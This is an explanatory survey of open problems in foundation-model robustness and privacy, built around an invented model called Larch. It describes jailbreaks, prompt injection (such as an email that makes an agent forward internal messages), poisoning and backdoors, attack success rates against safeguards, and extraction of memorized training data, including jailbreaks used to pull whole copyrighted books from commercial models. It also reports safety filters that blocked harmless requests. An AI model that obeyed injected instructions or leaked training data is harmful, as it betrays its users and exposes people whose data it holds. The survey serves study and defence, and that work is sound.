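# Robustness, privacy and information preservation in foundation models: open research problems and why reuse keeps them open

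## What are foundation models, and what are they being asked to guarantee?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once, on broad data, and that other people then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Others generate images or video, or match pictures to captions. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) chose the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for other systems. They added that nobody could yet tell whether the foundation was sound.

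Anyone who builds on a foundation model has reason to want it to behave acceptably when its input is hostile or strange, to not reveal its training data, and to not lose or distort information. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee all three for a capable general-purpose model, and building one model on top of another makes this harder.

### Training a model, and reusing it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For a language model, the training program takes a passage and hides a word, or everything after a certain point. The model predicts what is missing, and the program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. These steps are repeated an enormous number of times. Because the hidden text is itself the right answer, nobody has to label anything, and developers can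 train on text from across the web, far more of it than anyone could read or check.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and customers use it to adapt a model to their own field. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, without needing the teacher's weights or original data.

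Larch is an invented model. A company pretrains it on several trillion words from the web, then fine-tunes it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. The pretraining text includes a few dozen pages about a rare metabolic disease, with the correct drug dose for infants, and one old forum post in which a woman gives her name and phone number.

To use Larch, a hospital's software sends a doctor's notes over the internet to the company's servers and gets back a draft discharge letter. The hospital never holds the model's weights, so if the company alters Larch, the letters change immediately.

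The company also publishes the weights, which makes Larch an open-weight model. A legal-software firm downloads them and fine-tunes its copy on contracts. A volunteer compresses Larch by quantization, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a laptop. Someone else merges the contract version with a medical version, combining their weights arithmetically into a single model with some of the abilities of each.

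A start-up sends Larch a million questions and distils the answers into its own small student model. Larch's users post articles, product reviews and code that Larch wrote, and when a different company gathers web text two years later, it collects a good deal of this writing with no label showing that it came from Larch. Larch's maker also deliberately uses Larch to write synthetic data (training data produced by a model) for Larch 2. Each step from one model's text to the next model's weights is called a model generation.

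*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One of the smaller trees it shows starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and has 146 derivatives on five levels. Of the eighteen models made directly from Granite 3.1, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of those fine-tunes had descendants. The trees record only reuse of weights, so they don't link a distilled student to its teacher, or a model to another model whose articles it learned from.

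Even the weight-based record is very incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026 and cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models there have no parent listed. Listing a parent is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify the entry.

Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, divided AI developers into the providers of foundation models and their adapters. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found, between these two groups, a layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to an online community, lmstudio-community,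 ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Someone who downloads a model from an intermediary may not know which model it was derived from or what data it was trained on.

### The three aims

Robustness is the most familiar of the three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, defines a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended across a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar and deliberately hostile inputs. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, an input that makes Larch produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that Larch reads, such as a referral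 letter, divert it from the doctor's task. In poisoning, an attacker plants training data to change the finished model's behaviour, sometimes creating a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Larch also has to cope with inputs that aren't attacks, such as a ward's odd abbreviations or the same question in different words.

Privacy means that Larch should not reveal what its training data contained about particular people. Memorization is when a model stores training text in its weights and can reproduce it, and extraction is getting the model to output that text. The most obvious privacy failure would be a stranger extracting the phone number. A subtler failure is membership inference, in which an outsider works out only that a certain record was in the training data, which is still harmful if the data came from a clinic. The main formal protection is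 differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data can change the trained model. Although the woman's post was public, Bommasani and colleagues argue that taking people's data out of its intended context is itself a privacy concern.

"Information-preserving" is not a standard term. It stands here for four demands that researchers mostly study apart:

- Larch should hold the facts in its training data, rare ones such as the infant dose included.
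- It should report those facts accurately.
- When it rewrites a doctor's notes as a letter, the letter should contain what the notes contained.
- The text it writes should pass on the variety of the original data to later models. Repeated training on model output can bring on model collapse, the loss of rare content and later of quality.

Part of this list has a counterpart in the literature on hallucination, the usual name for confident false output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates errors of factuality, which conflict with what is true in the world, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with the user's instructions, the source text or the model's own earlier output. An output can contain one kind of error without the other. Larch's letter would be unfaithful, for example, if it replaced an unusual dose in the doctor's notes with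 the textbook dose.

These goals can conflict. The infant dose and the phone number both appear on very few of the pages Larch learned from, but its maker wants it to retain only the dose.

### One model under many systems

Bommasani and colleagues compared the security role of a foundation model to that of an operating system. So many applications depend on it that it may become a single point of failure. Poisoned pretraining data might affect every application adapted from the model, and they cited work in which a targeted attack on an image-and-text model required altering only two of three million training examples. If a foundation model has memorized private text, every downstream system (any product that changes the model's weights or calls the model) could expose that text. The provider is also a single point of trust. At the time, anyone who used GPT-3 through OpenAI had to upload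 their data, sensitive or not, to the company's servers, and the hospital is in the same position with Larch's maker.

The same paper also argues that applications can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses, so a well-defended foundation model could act as a "choke point" that protects everything built on it. It compares such a model to an operating system or a web browser, which is a prime target but whose maker can spend far more on defence than the developer of any one application. The paper offers modest evidence for this. It cites an earlier finding that a model robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) can stay robust after adaptation to another task. On poisoning, it says only that a provider who could "(somehow)" defend against it could offer that guarantee to customers.

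The comparison with operating systems does not extend to how repairs are delivered. An operating system's maker can send an update to the machines that run it. If Larch's maker repairs a flaw, the hospital gets the repair with its next call, but the law firm's copy, the laptop version and the merged model stay as they were until somebody rebuilds them. The start-up's student model has its own weights, and nobody can recall the articles. Shared protection is therefore most plausible for models that people call through a provider, or for defences that a developer builds in before release. Shared failure can reach further, but only experiments can show by which routes a flaw spreads.

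Models also share more than weights. Schneider described three forms of homogenization: new systems may derive from a few models, trained on a few datasets, by a few organizations. Two rival models with no common ancestor could share a defect because their makers collected the same web pages.

### From ten problems to the present list

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) is an early list of such problems, sorted by the classical goals of computer security. It too compares foundation models to an operating system and calls them a single point of failure.

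| Goal | Problems in the 2021 inventory |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality of the training data | auditing whether a developer used someone's data; membership inference; reconstruction of training examples; inference of sensitive attributes |
| Confidentiality of the model | theft of its design settings; theft of its weights |
| Integrity | poisoning; backdoors; evasion (inputs altered to cause a wrong output) |
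| Availability | resource depletion (making the model needlessly costly to train or run) |

Jia and colleagues used "foundation model" to mean an encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into numbers for a separate classifier to use. They called several of the attacks on encoders largely unexplored. Membership inference, one technique on their list, threatens the privacy of a clinic's patients, but a writer could also use it to find out whether a company trained on her books, though without any formal guarantee of the answer. Every item on the list involves a wrongdoer. The list leaves out a model that gives an honest doctor an invented dose, and a later model that learns from that invention. These omissions make the list look more dated than anything it includes.

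Yang and colleagues, who cover work available up to May 2025, still list many of the same problems as open, and they add hallucination. Most defences against attack carry no formal guarantee, largely because attacks arrive as ordinary language, which is harder to formalize than a small change to an image. Defences also tend to block harmless requests. Fine-tuning with differential privacy still reduces performance considerably, as does scrubbing sensitive details from the data. Yang and colleagues question how serious the privacy threat is in practice, because known extraction attacks recover only a small fraction of the training data. The usual check for hallucination compares a model's statement with an outside knowledge base that nobody has fully vetted, and the checker is often another language model, which may hallucinate too.

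Some of this has since changed. Bengio and colleagues, writing in July 2026, report that leading models hallucinate less and that developers' defences have greatly raised the effort an attack requires. They also cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems.

### Three kinds of gap

A problem can be open for different reasons. People may not agree on a definition of success. They may agree on the goal but have no method that reaches it. Or they may have a method that works but no way to test whether it does.

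This distinction follows Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones about image classifiers. Bengio and colleagues divide the work of building trustworthy systems into similar steps, borrowed from safety engineering: specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it does it.

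The older problem of making image classifiers robust to attack remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, almost entirely because researchers lack a method that solves it. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the classifier should still give the right answer. This definition is exact, and researchers have strong ways to search for the worst case.

Jailbreaks also lack a definition, since "harmful" has no formal meaning. Researchers commonly have another language model judge what is harmful, which makes the definition somewhat circular. Unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses certain data, has become less well defined. The original task was to remove one data point so that the result is indistinguishable from a model that never trained on it, and exact solutions exist for small classifiers. With language models,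 the request became "remove what it knows about bioweapons", which doesn't correspond to any list of data points. Larch's maker can say what it would mean to delete the forum post, but much less clearly what it would mean to delete everything Larch holds about the woman.

Membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, lacks a practical test. The proper check is to retrain the model without the record and compare, but a single training run for a large model can cost millions of dollars. Near-copies also make the result harder to interpret, because a model can learn the plot of a novel from reviews. In a table of difficulties across six research areas, Rando and colleagues marked defining and evaluating for membership inference but left solving blank, while they marked all three for poisoning and unlearning. Testing is harder still when services change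 without notice, because an outside tester cannot be sure which version of Larch answered.

A formal definition does not always help. Yang and colleagues call an output y a hallucination when

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε,

where f is the model, v is a check of y against the input and outside knowledge, and ε is a chosen threshold. All the difficulty has moved into v. For a disease that few people have written about, there may be very little to check against.

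Rando and colleagues discuss objections to the view that the field is stuck. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real attackers. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than earlier ones. Their reply to this second objection is that the average case has improved while the worst case has barely changed. Average-case improvement matters a great deal to a doctor who happens to phrase a question oddly, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

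## Why are models still not robust to hostile or unfamiliar inputs?

More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Language models have a similar but messier problem.

### The worst case for an image classifier

A developer ordinarily trains a classifier by adjusting its weights θ until its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, is small on average over the training pictures. To train it against attack, the developer minimises the worst loss instead:

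min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier, L the loss, δ the attacker's change to the picture, and E an average over pictures. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change to each picture that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than ε. The developer then looks for weights θ that keep the average of these worst losses low. A common limit is 8/255 of the full pixel range, so on a scale of 0 to 255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

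Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, most of which can take 17 settings. But the loss varies smoothly with these values, so a program can calculate for all of them at once whether raising or lowering each value makes the classifier more wrong, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. According to Rando and colleagues, automated attacks of this kind consistently found worst cases and did better than people.

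Limiting how much an attacker may change the input made progress measurable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines the worst case as the largest change in the output that any permitted change to the input can cause. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers can still bound it from both sides. An attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack achieved, and a certificate, a mathematical proof about the network, shows that it is no worse than a certain level. Without a limit on the input, neither bound would mean much, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

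Testers can also use the limit to check the attack itself. A larger ε should make an attack more successful, and with no limit it should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. Many researchers skipped such checks. As Schwinn and colleagues recount, later tests showed that most of the proposed defences were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Certificates are sounder, but most either don't scale to large datasets or need much more computing.

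Robustness to small changes was also only a minimum requirement. A classifier could meet it and still fail on a photograph taken in fog.

### What language takes away

The company that makes Larch wants the model never to help anyone build a weapon. To test this the way others tested image classifiers, it would need to say what counts as help, which inputs an attacker may use, and how to find the worst of those inputs.

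Early studies judged whether a jailbreak had worked by searching the model's answer for certain phrases. Language-model judges have largely replaced this method, but Rando and colleagues list several ways they go wrong. Many count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with something very like the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the two make the same mistakes. People are not a dependable alternative, since someone without expertise cannot easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Attackers can also target the judge. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) built an automated attack that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, when it was used as a judge.

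Some benchmarks also measure developers' policy choices along with robustness. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of tests that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so the models do it without any attack, which lowers their robustness scores.

Limiting how much an attacker could change a picture made sense because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, should change the classifier's answer. But Larch should withhold weapon instructions whatever the user types, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any text. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, and doesn't need to preserve the model's other abilities as long as it produces the dangerous answer. Researchers haven't settled which inputs count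 as attacks. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks Larch to repeat it will get harmful output but learn nothing new.

The worst input is also harder to find in text than in images. No value lies halfway between two words, so the method of small adjustments that works on pixels gives much weaker guidance, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Attack programs have often aimed for a substitute goal, such as getting the model to begin its reply with agreement. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, and cite 2024 work in which people found better attacks than programs did. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks often failed even against undefended models. When an attack fails, a tester therefore cannot tell whether the defence was good or the attack was bad.

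This part of the argument is somewhat dated. Gray Swan, a security firm, now trains attack programs by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks, and OpenAI uses an attack program called GPT-Red to train its models. These programs are much stronger than the attack programs of 2024. But nobody can prove how close they come to the worst case, as one can with a certificate for a small image classifier.

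### Prompt injection

Success is often much easier to define for prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request to forward a month of internal messages. An AI agent reads the request when the user asks it to summarise the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards the messages, so no judge has to decide whether the result was harmful.

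The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the email as text in the same input, and must work out which instructions to follow. Anybody who can write a referral letter can therefore put instructions into Larch's input.

Rando and colleagues argue that the difficulty here lies mostly in finding attacks and testing them. A tester has to build a convincing inbox, browser or bank account, and because each new task takes a lot of work to add, many studies use only a few simulated ones. An attack can also unfold over many steps without the attacker ever seeing the intermediate results. Commercial systems keep changing, and few open models have been good enough agents to serve as fixed test subjects instead. Even well-equipped testers make mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labelled as coming from models without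 extended reasoning, when the models had in fact been using it because a default setting had changed.

### Reasons to be less pessimistic

Rando and colleagues set out four views opposed to their own, and all of them deserve a serious hearing.

One view is that the vagueness is a sign of maturity. Real attackers have no reason to respect a limit of 8/255. Researchers studied that limit because it was hard enough to teach them something, and because any robust classifier would have to pass the test. They could set up a similar exercise for language models, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words to a request, but they have mostly chosen to deal with real attackers and accept looser definitions as a result. Rando and colleagues agree that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating when the harm is plain, but they doubt that a field that cannot solve the exercises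 will solve the real problem. Schwinn and colleagues likewise want researchers to measure one type of harm at a time, on open models that others can retest.

Another view is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than securing an image classifier, because a language model only has to avoid outputs that are forbidden in every context, while the label "guacamole" is right for a picture of guacamole and wrong for a picture of a cat. Some researchers have found patterns in a model's internal activity that signal a forbidden answer, and a developer might block the answer whenever the pattern appears. But a person can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones, so that no single answer is forbidden. Similar detectors for altered images looked promising until attackers designed inputs to evade them, and researchers have already found weaknesses in the language-model versions.

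### Filters around the model

Many companies use several defences because they do not expect any one to hold. If each layer stops most of what the others miss, attackers need more time and run a greater risk of detection, which may be enough even without proof that the system is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated system with secret parts, and so may not find its weaknesses before an attacker does.

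The most thoroughly documented layers are classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with one classifier for the input and another for the output. People spent thousands of hours trying to defeat it. The grader had a list of topics that a useful answer to each dangerous question would cover, and checked whether the model's answer covered enough of them. This test is much narrower than judging whether an answer is harmful in general, and is close to what Schwinn and colleagues recommend.

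*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares this design with three later ones:

- A single classifier reads the request and the answer together, which helps when the answer looks innocent on its own.
- Two such classifiers work in sequence.
- The version for commercial use starts with a linear probe, a very simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced internally. The probe costs little to run. A slower stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines what the first stage flags.

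The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions and those answers score at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Testers found the fewest such vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the commercial version, making it the most robust of the four by this measure. It also used computing power most efficiently, and the paper describes its refusal rate in the first week of real use as acceptable. These results suggest that a defence can improve both robustness and computational efficiency, although the robustness measure includes only the vulnerabilities that these testers found.

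Safeguards against dangerous requests also affect ordinary users. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a low trigger rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one session in a thousand were dangerous and the safeguards triggered in forty, at least 39 of those forty alarms would be false. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

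Developers can also add a filter for an attack they already know about. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This is a real repair, but the figure applies only to that technique and can't be used to estimate how well the classifier would block a new one.

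### How much harder are newer models to attack?

The remaining view is that newer models are harder to attack. With results from 2026, the evidence for it is much stronger than it was when Rando and colleagues first wrote.

Prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred in a Gray Swan test covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

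Gray Swan has built a newer benchmark from a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It contains about 1,800 prompt injections that worked well across several models and were designed to cause serious harm, such as data theft or unintended payments. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
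|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The figures for the last two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies show a large improvement from one model to the next, but comparisons between companies are less reliable because OpenAI had its safeguards on, while Anthropic left off its specific protections against prompt injection and kept its general filters. Those filters sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8, but this barely changed how often attacks succeeded.

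Scores also depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. In an earlier round, covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Both rates are more than twice as high in Anthropic's September figures, which cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks and use a slightly different set-up.

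The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 2.3% on similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also reports that browser attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, still work on newer models when the additional safeguards are off. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

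Attackers who adapt to a published defence usually get past it, which shows that the defence is less effective than the original paper reported. For this reason, Anthropic warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks and also uses Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. Without special protection, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Prompt injection detectors reduced these figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

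Claude Sonnet 5, with the same detectors and extended reasoning, lost only 5 scenarios. Fable 5.1 did much worse than Sonnet 5 here despite having the best score in the table above, so a model's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another.

These tests deliberately favor the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know exactly what system they face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to notice. OpenAI takes a similar approach in one jailbreak test, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks. GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models on this measure, against attack programs quite different from those used in its training.

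### One attempt and a thousand attempts

Suppose that a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of the first thousand is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

In OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted the attack on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeed has therefore fallen to about one eighteenth of what it was. But if attempts were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the defence would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

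In practice, attempts are not independent, and published success rates over many attempts are well below what independence would predict. At 4.7% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would almost certainly have produced a success, but the measured rate was 63%. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to only 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If Shade's attempts had been independent, its 2.05% success rate and 200 attempts per scenario would have been expected to produce a success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in 18.

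Some tasks withstood all 200 attack attempts, while others failed repeatedly. In the 18 tasks where at least one attack succeeded, about 4.6% of attempts did, more than twice the overall rate. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know which kind of task it has, and it can't learn that from the average.

Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from failures and can reuse whatever works. In Anthropic's example, a criminal who has found one effective email can send it to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An attack that works on Larch could likewise be reused against the many hospitals that might call it through its maker's servers. It may or may not work on a fine-tuned copy.

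### Ordinary variation

Most people who give a model strange input mean no harm. They use local abbreviations, misspell words, or ask about something that was rare in the training data. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the mix of text in that data, but this doesn't guarantee a low loss on a different mix.

Suppose an abbreviation appears in one of every 10,000 notes Larch was trained on, and Larch misreads half the notes that contain it. This adds only 0.005 percentage points to its error rate on the training mix, too little for anyone to notice. On a ward where one note in five contains the abbreviation, Larch gets 10% of notes wrong, even though only the abbreviation's frequency has changed. Broad pretraining helps because fewer inputs are entirely new, and the hospital could fine-tune a copy on the ward's own notes once someone discovers that the ward is different.

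Rewording is easier to test. If a doctor asks for the same infant dose in ten different ways, Larch should give the same answer every time. The tester needs to be sure that the questions are equivalent, since "infants" and "children under two" may call for different doses. Consistent answers also don't show that the dose is correct, because Larch could repeat the same mistake.

Maloyan proposes a formal measure for a model that makes a definite decision, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. R_class is the probability, on average, that the decision stays the same after a small change to the input. Under the thesis's assumptions, a model's vulnerability V to attacks that make only small changes satisfies

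V ≤ 1 − R_class.

If 98% of decisions survive small changes, attacks that make only such changes can succeed at most 2% of the time. For free text, where there is no single decision to compare, a related measure is how much the model's next-word probabilities shift. The bound is useful for typing errors and minor edits, but it does not cover a paragraph of instructions hidden in a referral letter, because that is a large change. For such attacks, Maloyan offers only a model fitted to experimental results.

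## Why do models reveal their training data?

Knowing English helps Larch predict most of the forum post that contains the woman's phone number, but nothing it has learned elsewhere helps with the digits. It can only get better at predicting them by storing them in some form. Memorization is therefore a by-product of the same training that teaches Larch grammar and medicine, and some of it may be necessary for accuracy. Models memorize only a fraction of their training data, though, and researchers don't fully understand why they memorize some texts and not others.

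### Measuring memorization

To test for memorization, researchers usually give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one, and 50 tokens are about 37 English words. Developers often report the results when they release a model, and Google ran tests of this kind on VaultGemma, a model it trained with differential privacy.

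Most studies of memorization generate one output per prompt, always taking the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss memorized text. For one passage, the first choice of Pythia 12B, an open research model, matched the training text for 36 tokens in a row. The correct 37th token was its second choice, so the output diverged from the original and never returned to it. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likelier tokens instead. When Pythia did the same, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

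The chance of getting a whole passage is the product of the chances of getting each token:

p_z = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_50

Here p_1 is the probability of the first correct token after the prompt, p_2 that of the second given the first, and so on. If each is 0.95, then p_z = 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077, so the passage appears in about 7.7% of samples, or one in 13. At 0.90 per token, it appears in about one in 200. A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate p_z in one pass, without drawing samples. Someone who draws n samples gets the passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)^n, by the same reasoning as for repeated attacks. With p_z at 7.7%, nine samples give a better than even chance of getting the passage, and 29 give a 90% chance.

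The single-answer test would produce this passage every time, because a token with a probability of 95% is always the first choice. The test can therefore overstate the risk from one ordinary query and understate the risk from many. Hayes and colleagues tried both measures on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of them in the single-answer test, but could reproduce 9.04% given enough samples. To check that these matches weren't due to chance, they ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 samples, 4.4% of the training passages had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 0.3% of the other passages.

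Repeated attempts are a realistic threat to the woman in the forum post, because a stranger who gets five different phone numbers from Larch can ring all five.

Counting only exact matches can underestimate how much training data a model reveals. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that can be extracted from Llama 1 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta. A test that checks a single answer misses the passage because that answer differs slightly from the book. Sampling has a 14.3% chance of producing the exact passage, and the chance rises to at least 35.8% if two close variants also count.

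Counting every close variant is impossible, since there are more than a trillion ways to change just two of the 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 or so most likely partial completions at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The true risk can't be lower than this sum. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

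### What makes a text easier to extract

Carlini and others established the main causes in early work. In 2019 they planted unique sequences, known as canaries, in training data and measured how much more probability the trained model gave them than similar sequences that were not in the data. In 2021 they extracted real training text from a language model. Studies over the next two years found that a model reproduces a text more readily if the text is repeated in the training data, if the model is larger, or if the prompt includes more of the original.

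Each time a passage is repeated in the training data, the training program has another chance to raise the probability of its words. Hayes and colleagues confirmed this with phone numbers that occurred several times in Pythia's training data. A phone number that other websites have copied is therefore more likely to be revealed than one in a single post. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but they are unlikely to catch every quotation and near-copy.

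Within a family of models, larger models reveal more of their training data. The single-answer rate on the Enron emails was 0.76% for Pythia 1B, 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% for Pythia 12B. But a larger model doesn't always memorize more of a given text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia 12B had memorized slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had, counting only passages that a model had at least a 50% chance of producing.

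Lengthening the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens uncovered more memorized text, but the gains shrank, and large parts of some books never became extractable. The standard 50-token prompt therefore misses some of what a model has stored.

### Whole books

In the same study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, starting a new 100-token test every ten characters. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized almost all of *1984*. It also produced a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when prompted with the book's first few words. A model that memorizes little on average may therefore still have memorized a particular author's book,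 or a particular patient's records if they were in its training set.

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether such safeguards worked on four commercial models. Apart from a sentence or two from the start of each book, all the text had to come from the model. They scored the output by near-verbatim recall:

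nv-recall = m / |B|

|B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages in the right order. A program finds runs of matching words, joins those with only small gaps between them, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This excludes chance resemblances, but also some real copying, such as passages that come out in the wrong order.

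The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak needed to start? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes, 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes, 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

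Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. One of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*, failed the opening test on all four models, as did a novel from July 2025 that was almost certainly too recent to be in their training data. A small percentage can still be a lot of text; 4.0% of *Harry Potter*, for example, is about 3,200 words.

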